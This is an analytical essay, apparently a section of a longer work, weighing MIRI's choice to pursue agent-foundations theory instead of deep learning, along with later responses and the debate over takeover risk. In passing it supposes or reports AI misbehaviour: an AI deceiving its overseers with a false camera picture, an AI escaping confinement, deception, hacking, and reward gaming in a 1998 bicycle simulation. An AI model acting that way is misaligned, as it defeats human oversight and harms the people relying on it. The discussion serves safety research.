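In 2013, Muehlhauser ranked Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and their probabilities, as fairly transparent. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If three yes-or-no variables point to it, the table has eight rows and is easy to read, but if thirty do, it has 2³⁰ rows, just over a billion, which is too many for a person to read.

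Labeling the variables is a further difficulty. If programmers write the network by hand, they can label a variable "diamond", but they must also write down all the other knowledge the machine needs, a task that defeated the builders of expert systems. If the machine learns the network from data, it can add unlabeled variables wherever they improve its predictions. To find out what the 48,113th variable stands for, a researcher would have to look at the cases in which it is active, as interpretability researchers do with neural networks. A large set of learned rules is also hard to understand because, as Søgaard points out about decision trees, nobody can follow millions of nested conditions, however clear each one is.

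A Bayesian network would still have some advantages, because each number in it has a definite meaning, while a single weight in a neural network usually has none. But a principled design would remain understandable at the size of a modern AI model only if somebody had a theory of how a machine can learn a very large model and keep it in a form people can search. This was an open research problem in 2015, and MIRI's defenders can't assume it had a solution.

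### How a theory could help before anyone had a design

MIRI's research could be useful even without a finished design. Rice and Manheim describe several routes from theory to safer AI, which differ in how much the theorists have to achieve.

The least demanding aim is to notice particular ways in which an AI might fail, as Wei Dai hoped decision theory would help people do. Deconfusion is more ambitious, and Nate Soares illustrated it in 2018 with infinity. A child told that 8 plus infinity equals infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. According to Soares, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but later ones worked out which operations make sense, and a student can now learn the answer without being as clever as they were. He hoped that AI developers could inherit clearer ideas about goals and optimisation in the same way.

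Two further routes require what Rice and Manheim call a precise theory, one that people can build on through at least two levels of abstraction. Their example is an economic theory that uses personal preferences to explain markets, and markets to explain inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is useful at one level, but its errors grow when people build further conclusions on it. A precise theory of agents might let developers build an AI from the ground up, or predict how an arbitrary AI will behave.

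Rice and Manheim reduce the case for making this research a priority to a logical formula:

AI safety matters, *and* safety research on machine learning is unpromising, *and* (an imprecise theory helps, *or* a precise theory exists and helps, *or* a theory can predict arbitrary agents)

The brackets make the case easier to defend, because any one of the three routes is enough. But the second condition is hard to meet, because if research on trained networks is promising, theory may still be worth some effort but no longer deserves priority. Critics also replied that work on machine learning clears up confusion, so even someone who wants deconfusion needn't study ideal agents. Wei Dai worried that the theory might help people build powerful AI sooner, and gave this as one reason for stopping his own research on decision theory.

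Deconfusion has the best record of these routes, though mainly because of MIRI's arguments rather than its theorems. Soares recalled that in 1998 even serious thinkers said that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted it to. Fewer people now assume that an AI that knows what people want will want it too, and MIRI deserves some of the credit. Open Philanthropy judged in 2016 that MIRI had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of aligning an AI's values. But explaining the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it doesn't require a mathematical theory of ideal agents.

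### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had strong doubts about the mathematics. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months and found reviewers for them. Pairs of technical advisers, drawn from Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, reviewed the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also took part in the review. Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

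Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in theorem provers, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

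The sample was not entirely fair to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute and partly to avoid papers that Christiano had helped write. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published and could only present in person. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics, but they are better evidence about its relevance because the advisers knew both the alignment problem and deep learning well.

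MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were mostly reasonable. It pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, and suggested that it had explained them badly or that nobody could have judged their importance from the papers alone.

Later events partly supported MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have let it grow faster. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which can justify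 a grant even when success is unlikely.

Dewey explained his own doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory, and that developers who didn't understand what they were building might cause a catastrophe. But he had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also preferred having AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. An AI wouldn't need to understand human values perfectly for this to work. If it understood people well enough to ask before doing anything drastic, they could correct its remaining mistakes.

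Dewey gave a 20% chance that MIRI's theory, once mature, would significantly help people align the first advanced AI systems if hardly anybody did other alignment research. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to 10%. Both figures assume that the theory matures, so someone who gave it a one-in-five chance of maturing in time would reduce the 10% to 2%.

Soares replied that small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. Programs that read or write past the end have caused security holes ever since. Soares didn't expect most flaws in an AI's design to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that developers would see that their system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. On the lack of precedents,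 he argued that AIXI mostly combined ideas people were already using, and that probability theory was a better example of useful basic theory.

Probability theory shows that foundations can help engineers, but not how quickly. In his 2015 post, Soares noted that the chess computer Deep Blue came forty-six years after Shannon's paper on chess. At that rate, practical results from the 2014 agenda would arrive in 2060. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size to continue testing the idea, which seems sensible given a small chance of a large benefit.

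### The search for new foundations

The programme MIRI started in 2017 was its most direct attempt to produce an alternative to neural networks. In 2018 Soares described one of its aims as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", with transparency built in from the start. The new method was supposed to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to align. MIRI didn't expect it to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use, and Soares warned that it would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

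The second aim was to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition" without going back to hand-written symbolic AI. The third was to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any yet put into a computer program.

MIRI disclosed almost nothing about the technical content apart from the style of programming. Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He admitted that, for now, people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. None of the researchers expected the work to end soon.

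Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that MIRI was moving away from the project. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left.

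These explanations have different implications for the third premise. If MIRI carried out the project badly, another team might succeed. If the problem is extremely hard, a principled design may be possible but not in time. If the theory was wrong, this approach won't produce one. MIRI hadn't published the work, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Some of its staff still had hope for the theory, and a few kept trying to rescue it. Lack of money is not a good explanation, because MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year and had received so much support that it held no fundraiser.

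Meanwhile MIRI continued its public theoretical work. One result was infra-Bayesianism, a way to reason when every hypothesis may be wrong, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. It addresses a weakness in the formula for the box. The formula works only if one of the programs on the computer's list is correct, but an agent smaller than its world can't have a complete description of that world on its list. MIRI also employed Evan Hubinger, who spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of which extended existing machine learning.

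### What happened to the theorists

The agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and championed the team, had become steadily more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it continue as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was best to part ways. Scott Garrabrant and others planned to carry on as independent researchers.

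Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about more than their own team's work. According to Malo Bourgon's 2024 update, they both thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should try to enhance human intelligence instead. By then, the two people most responsible for the bet no longer thought anyone now alive could find a principled solution, at least without such enhancement. They may be too pessimistic, since they had also rejected most other people's proposals. But anyone who defends MIRI's choice by saying that theory was the only tractable approach has to explain why its leaders stopped believing it was tractable.

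In his post about leaving MIRI, Demski wrote that he would go on working on tiling, looking for conditions under which an AI that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He hoped the same mathematics would show when people can justifiably trust an AI. He thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed research considerably by cutting it off from outside feedback. He also recalled that there had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what.

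That remark bears on the fourth premise. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI hoped to pass its understanding on, before anyone built general AI, to the people who would need it. If a senior researcher didn't know how this would happen, MIRI probably had no detailed plan for getting developers to use its results.

### Proofs about what an AI produces

Other people have taken up parts of the idea. One approach, guaranteed-safe AI, requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, an exact statement of what must not happen there, and a proof that the AI's actions will comply with it. The AI that proposes the actions can be an ordinary neural network, because a separate program checks the proof.

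For example, suppose that a tank holds 100 litres and up to 5 litres flow in each minute. A neural network proposes a rule: whenever the tank holds 90 litres or more, drain 6 litres a minute. If the tank starts below 95 litres, it can never overflow:

below 90 litres: next level < 90 + 5 = 95

from 90 to 95 litres: next level ≤ current level + 5 − 6 < 95

Nobody has to trust the network or know how it came up with the rule. But if a burst pipe lets in 8 litres a minute, the model is wrong, and the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. A tank is also easy to describe, whereas it would be much harder to state exactly what counts as manipulating someone, or to model a society well enough to prove that an AI will not harm it.

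The largest test of this approach is the Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann explains in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that leading AI models could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. One part of the programme, Technical Area 2, was meant to develop the machine learning the programme needed, but ARIA cancelled this part before choosing a team for its main phase.

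The reason was almost the opposite of MIRI's for giving up in 2020, which was partly that AI was advancing too fast for its theory. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said that the last four or five leading models had improved so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. He therefore saw much less value in paying a separate team to develop them. The programme continues with a narrower focus on mathematical tools for checking systems and on using them in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, has become its technical adviser.

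### Theories of networks that already exist

Other researchers in the agent foundations tradition study trained networks, or at least want their theories to apply to them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is unusual in openly pursuing the most ambitious goal on Rice and Manheim's list, a theory that would help people predict arbitrary agents. Like Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, he models his approach on the physics of gases.

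Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests one way to solve the diamond problem. To predict how a gas will push on a piston, you need to know its pressure but almost nothing about its individual molecules. If most of the world can be summarised like this, very different minds should discover roughly the same summaries, and an AI's concept of diamond would probably be close to ours. People might then find that concept in a network that nobody had designed to be readable. The hypothesis is easier to believe for things like diamonds and trees than for concepts like honesty or consent, which people disagree about.

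Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns what a network learns and when. Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and a solution that leaves more freedom in the weights is in that sense simpler. For a learner that follows the laws of probability, the theory says that the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest

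n × L + λ × log n

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose that a simple method has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 179 and 445, so the simple method wins. With 100,000, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the complicated method wins. A learner could therefore switch to a different way of solving a problem as it gets more data, even if its error hardly changes.

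Researchers have looked for such changes in small language models during training. Detecting them would help alignment if it could show when a network acquires a new goal. But λ is a single number, and it can show at most that a network has changed its method, not what the new method is. Gradient descent also follows the laws of probability approximately at best.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began with a puzzle similar to Soares's. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. If the AI learns to please the owners, it might protect the diamond or feed the camera a false picture. ARC wants a formal explanation of why a network behaves well during training, in a form a computer can use. If the network later gave the same reassuring picture for a different reason, the computer would flag it. People wouldn't have to understand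 the explanation, which might be as large as the network.

Like MIRI, ARC wants an explanation, but it does not require a readable design. A developer could therefore apply ARC's method to a network it had already trained, which makes adoption much easier, though the technical task may be no easier. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a network close to the size of a leading model, and ARC still has to show that a computer can find one with a reasonable amount of computation.

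### Who would build the slower machine

Even a successful theory of transparent design would have needed a developer willing to use it. Soares acknowledged in 2015 that working out how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it, but MIRI left that problem to others.

Some arithmetic shows how hard this would be. Suppose that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls to a third every year, and that a transparent design costs *k* times as much to run as a neural network of equal ability. A company with a fixed budget that chose the transparent design would fall behind by

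years behind = log k / log 3

If the design cost ten times as much, the company would be about two years behind its rivals, and if it cost a thousand times as much, more than six. Yudkowsky expected rivals to catch up with a careful leader within a couple of years, so even the tenfold cost would use up the whole lead. These figures are only illustrative, but MIRI said in 2018 that it wasn't trying to compete on efficiency.

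AI companies do make some sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But postponing one product is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the method behind all of them. OpenAI's reported use of looped Transformers even suggests it will give up some readability for efficiency.

A transparent design would have a better chance if it were one part of a larger system, or if governments required it. Power grid operators and banks already pay for reliability, and they could use proofs about a small piece of software without giving up neural networks elsewhere. Dalrymple himself doubts that developers will wait for anything more ambitious. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he says that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time "given the economic pressure", and that the next best thing is to control the damage.

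## What deep learning's success shows about the bet

In 2017, MIRI set out to replace gradient descent, the method that has produced every leading AI system of 2026. People who accept this history still disagree about whether it discredits MIRI's choice.

### Three readings of the result

Some critics think deep learning's success shows that the bet failed. They argue that the systems that matter are neural networks, so years of work on ideal agents taught nobody how to make those systems safe. Jacob Cannell told Soares in 2015 that neural networks were replacing the alternatives almost everywhere. A later critic complained that MIRI had in effect bet against neural networks by hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy, and by ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning.

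A commenter who had worked in and around machine learning since the 1990s went further, and thought MIRI's papers repeated a classic mistake, which is to assume that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly readable. An old-fashioned spam filter is readable. It takes the general odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a number for each word:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

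If "prize" is ten times as common in spam as in other mail, its ratio is 10, and anyone can see why the filter rejected a message. But a robot's camera supplies brightness values instead of words, and a value of 143 for one pixel is hardly evidence of an apple. The robot needs a large table of weights to turn a million such values into "probably an apple, possibly a Coke can", and nobody can read that table. The commenter thought that anyone who mounted a camera on a robot vacuum cleaner would learn this within a year.

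If that is right, MIRI could not have found a readable competitor to neural networks, because none existed. The argument is strongest for perception, where Yudkowsky was already willing to accept opaque components in 2013. It doesn't show that the part of an AI that sets its goals must be just as unreadable. The commenter didn't find the result reassuring. On some questions, MIRI thinks humanity is playing Russian roulette with six bullets loaded, and the commenter would have guessed four or five.

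Yudkowsky and Soares think events have confirmed their warning. They had argued that alignment would be hard even for people who built an AI from parts they thoroughly understood, and companies now grow AIs they can't explain. A MIRI employee recalled that people used to say any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI off the internet and let only a few monitored staff talk to it. MIRI argued that a clever enough AI would escape anyway. Today laboratories train their models on the internet, let anyone talk to them and often let them run their own code. Gwern Branwen similarly thinks Yudkowsky was right to worry about black boxes, though wrong about the timing.

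On the mixed reading, MIRI was right that opaque AI is dangerous but wasted years on the wrong remedy. Daniel Dewey came close to this view in 2017, when he agreed that building AI without understanding it could cause a catastrophe but preferred to have AI systems learn from people. Dario Amodei also accepts that networks are opaque, but his company's remedy is interpretability. Soares and Yudkowsky have moved partway toward the mixed reading, since they no longer expect a theory to be ready in time.

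The mixed reading fits the record best, but "wrong about the remedy" could mean either that MIRI picked a worse remedy than others that were available or that no good remedy existed. In the second case, MIRI lost very little by its choice.

### The charge that MIRI never changed its mind

Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. In the review, *More Was Possible*, she accused them of being "persistently unable to update their priors". She wrote that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions about today's AI as about the AI he imagined in 2008, even though the two have completely different designs and training methods. She credited him for admitting that he had misjudged neural networks.

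Collier's best example is the book's second chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't control what AIs will want because they grow AIs instead of crafting them. But according to Collier, Yudkowsky already expected strange, uncontrollable values in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. He expected them then because he thought an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. If this shift is the real danger, it hardly matters how developers built the earlier version.

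She also thought growing an AI might make it safer. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and their faults have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people coming back. Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became jealous after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, was alarming in 2023, but developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

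Max Harms, a MIRI staff member speaking for himself, emphatically agreed in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), that the argument doesn't depend on any particular AI design. He said the book discusses language models because readers know them and because they show both which tools developers have and how little anyone understands their inner workings. He called this lack of understanding a "massive" reason why alignment is hard, though not the only one. He didn't remember Yudkowsky ever arguing mainly from a sudden shift in values. As he recalled it, the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would arrive at them.

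Harms also reported one change in Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky used to warn about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. Current methods have led him to expect a worse failure, because he thinks they are too crude to get that close. He now expects an AI whose goals look roughly right on the training data, but which would do something very different if it could pursue them to the limit.

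Harms and Collier also disagreed about how much people can learn from today's models. Harms said that MIRI considers such research insufficient, not irrelevant. In Harms's analogy, if astronomers discover an asteroid late, people may get only one attempt to deflect it, even though everything they know about spacecraft will help. Collier replied in the comments that she had overstated the role of a runaway intelligence explosion in the book, but she kept her main objection. She argued that if the fatal AI is only a stronger version of earlier ones, developers should be able to use what they learned from those, and that the book had claimed everyone *will* die, not that everyone might.

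Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) responds to a similar objection from the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that current work would be insufficient, even with help from AI systems and extra time bought by safeguards. He had hoped for the strongest version of the book's case and found the arguments worse than he expected. He and several other researchers broadly agree that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extreme, perhaps 1 to 40%, and that people should try many partial remedies at once. MacAskill is more optimistic than the others and has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%.

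Reviewers often complained that the book was too certain. In thezvi's collection of reviews, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford finds it overconfident but calls it "a much-needed missing piece". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment but disagrees that a superintelligence would inevitably win a fight against humanity. Deep learning has changed John Pressman's view the most. He thinks people have already solved the problem of getting human values into a machine, but that humanity is still on course to fail badly. Collier objected that the book had so much about particular designs, whereas the reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was disappointed not to find a detailed account of how modern AI works.

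Collier is right that the central conclusion survived a change in the technology, but several other conclusions did not. MIRI's leaders used to recommend research and now recommend a halt, and they have become much more pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Yudkowsky had warned of a significant risk for many years but began to call catastrophe highly probable only around the time deep learning took off. Another replied that people were mostly more worried because AI was coming sooner, which requires no opinion about neural networks except how fast they are progressing.

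Keeping a conclusion is reasonable if new facts don't bear on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite how developers build today's AI as evidence for their conclusion, so they can't dismiss every other fact about today's AI as irrelevant.

### If the argument never depended on the method

The reply that design doesn't matter protects MIRI's warning but weakens the defence of its research. If AI built by any method would be about equally dangerous, MIRI's reason for avoiding neural networks can't have been that their opacity made them especially dangerous.

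The exchange under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal suggests a way out. A critic asked there why deep learning had changed so little in MIRI's case. The employee who replied said the choice of method never mattered to the outcome, "except insofar as some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all". On this view, every method leads to disaster by default, but a readable one might give people a chance to prevent it. That is consistent, and it gives MIRI a reason to have looked for such a method. The size of the benefit would be

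benefit = P(success with a readable design) − P(success with an opaque one)

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's chances of a good outcome are 30% with a readable design and 5% with an opaque one. The search for a readable design was then well worth making, but the danger also depends heavily on the method, and every advance in reading neural networks should make MIRI noticeably more hopeful. If the chances are 3% and 1%, the method matters very little, but a perfect readable design would have improved humanity's prospects by only two percentage points. MIRI's defenders can't claim both that a readable design would have helped a lot and that the method hardly matters.

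In 2015, Soares expected the builders of general AI to understand it, so he seems to have been closer to the hopeful pair of numbers. By 2024, he and Yudkowsky had lost most of their hope in technical alignment, and both were closer to the gloomy pair. Their current argument therefore gives less support to their old research than the version they believed while doing it.

Yudkowsky has also explained MIRI's early use of logic without appealing to opacity. He wrote that when MIRI faced a large and confusing problem, it listed the deep obstacles and assumed away all but one, so that researchers could properly confront the one that remained. The early papers used logic because it removed some of the other obstacles, though he knew that logic describes the real world badly. On this account, using logic was a simplification, like ignoring air resistance when calculating a cannonball's path, rather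 than a bet against opaque AI.

This account fits the papers from 2013 to 2015 well. But it is the same as the general-theory argument, and anyone who relies on it has to give up the more impressive claim that MIRI foresaw the trouble with neural networks and avoided them.

A commenter who wanted to show that the case for doom owed little to deep learning searched Arbital, a website with many of Yudkowsky's articles on alignment. They found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function", a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. This supports MIRI's claim that its argument doesn't depend on the method used to build AI. It also shows that the argument depends instead on the idea that a very capable AI will act as if it were maximising something. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* argues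 that language models have provided very little evidence for this idea and some against it.

In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo noted that deep learning had produced powerful abilities without the self-rewriting AI that had been central to Yudkowsky's older story. He asked, in effect, whether this surprise should also weaken the idea that capable AIs will pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that the two ideas have little to do with each other and that the one about goals is much simpler. He may be right, but someone surprised about one part of a theory should usually become somewhat less sure of the others.

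### How much two observations count

The table compares how likely two observations were with each premise true and with it false. One is the rise of deep learning, and the other is that trained models mostly behave well. All the numbers are illustrative. Each premise starts at 50%, and each observation changes its odds by

new odds = old odds × (chance if the premise is true / chance if it is false)

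| Premise | Deep learning becomes powerful (if true / if false) | Trained models mostly behave well (if true / if false) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks are too opaque to align | 50% / 50% | 70% / 95% | 42% |
| Testing cannot replace understanding | 50% / 50% | 80% / 90% | 47% |
| A principled alternative was within reach in time | 40% / 60% | 80% / 80% | 40% |
| Developers would use the results | 30% / 60% | 70% / 90% | 28% |

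The power of deep learning weakens the premises about theorists and developers, because its early success left theorists less time and gave developers less reason to switch. Developers have even less reason to switch if their networks behave well, so the premise about them weakens the most. Deep learning's power has no bearing on the premises about opacity and testing.

Good behaviour is only weak evidence against the opacity premise, because the premise is compatible with good behaviour in the cases developers check. The table therefore lists a 70% chance of good behaviour even if the premise is true. Someone who read Yudkowsky as predicting constant trouble from weak models might put that chance at 30%, which would lower the probability of the premise to 24%.

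MIRI's supporters sometimes count only the observations that help them. The employee in the fundraiser exchange wrote that MIRI's predictions about how machines would go wrong at their present level, including deception and hacking, were coming true. If models have a 70% chance of mostly behaving well when the opacity premise is true, and a 95% chance when it is false, then their chances of frequently misbehaving are 30% and 5%. Frequent misbehaviour would be six times as likely if the premise were true, so seeing it would raise the premise's probability from 50% to 86%. Anyone who would accept that increase must also accept a smaller decrease when models mostly behave well, and anyone who thinks the good behaviour of weak models proves nothing must think the same of their bad behaviour.

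The record falls between the two outcomes, because audit scores have improved while agents have attacked other people's computers. How strongly those attacks support MIRI's position depends on whether its critics would have expected them too. Ordinary loopholes are poor evidence, because researchers knew about them before MIRI existed, and both optimists and pessimists about alignment would have predicted more of them. In a 1998 experiment, for example, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned a reward for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

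### The choice as it looked in 2013 to 2015

MIRI's leaders had to choose before most of this evidence existed, and even a sensible long shot usually fails. Suppose that a good but risky research programme has a 10% chance of success and a hopeless one has a 1% chance. If you began by thinking that MIRI's programme was equally likely to be either kind, its failure should lower your confidence that it was good but risky only from 50% to 48%.

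This also means that failure can hardly ever disprove the defence "we expected to fail". MIRI's clearest statement of that defence dates from about 2021, after deep learning had succeeded. At the time of the bet, Yudkowsky did say the problems were extremely difficult, but Soares wrote as someone who hoped to solve them.

The case for theory was reasonable. MIRI's three researchers could have added little to a field as crowded as deep learning, and hardly anyone else was working on their problems. The neural networks of the day classified pictures and played Atari games. They didn't make long plans or deceive people, so safety researchers could not be sure that lessons from studying them would carry over to later systems.

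However, far fewer people worked on the safety of deep learning than on deep learning itself. Soares expected others to develop tools for looking inside networks. But Yudkowsky had told Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013 that AI researchers usually give up on interpreting an algorithm when it proves difficult, and use it anyway. If he believed that, he had a good reason not to leave interpretability to those researchers. Muehlhauser had recommended investing in that work in the summer of 2013.

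Early work on neural networks would probably have had a modest benefit. The first interpretability methods failed on language models, and one or two more researchers might have sped up the development of better tools only slightly. Those researchers would also have known the engineers who later built the leading models. That might have helped MIRI more than any single result, because its plan for getting developers to use its theory was so vague. However, people who become good at understanding networks may also help make them more powerful.

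A small calculation shows when it would have been worth moving one of the three. Assume for illustration that the first person on a subject contributes 1 unit of value, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and that work on networks counts only if networks lead to advanced AI, which has probability *q*:

three on theory: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83

two on theory, one on networks: 1 + 1/2 + q = 1.5 + q

The split is better if *q* is above one third. In 2013 Yudkowsky apparently thought opaque networks had lost, so he had little reason to divide such a small team. By 2015 a *q* of one third no longer looked high. Cannell was telling Soares that networks were taking over, and deep learning had made rapid progress in vision and speech. MIRI's leaders could still reasonably have kept most of the team on theory, but they should probably have moved one person to work on networks about a year before they assigned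 half the team to machine learning in May 2016.
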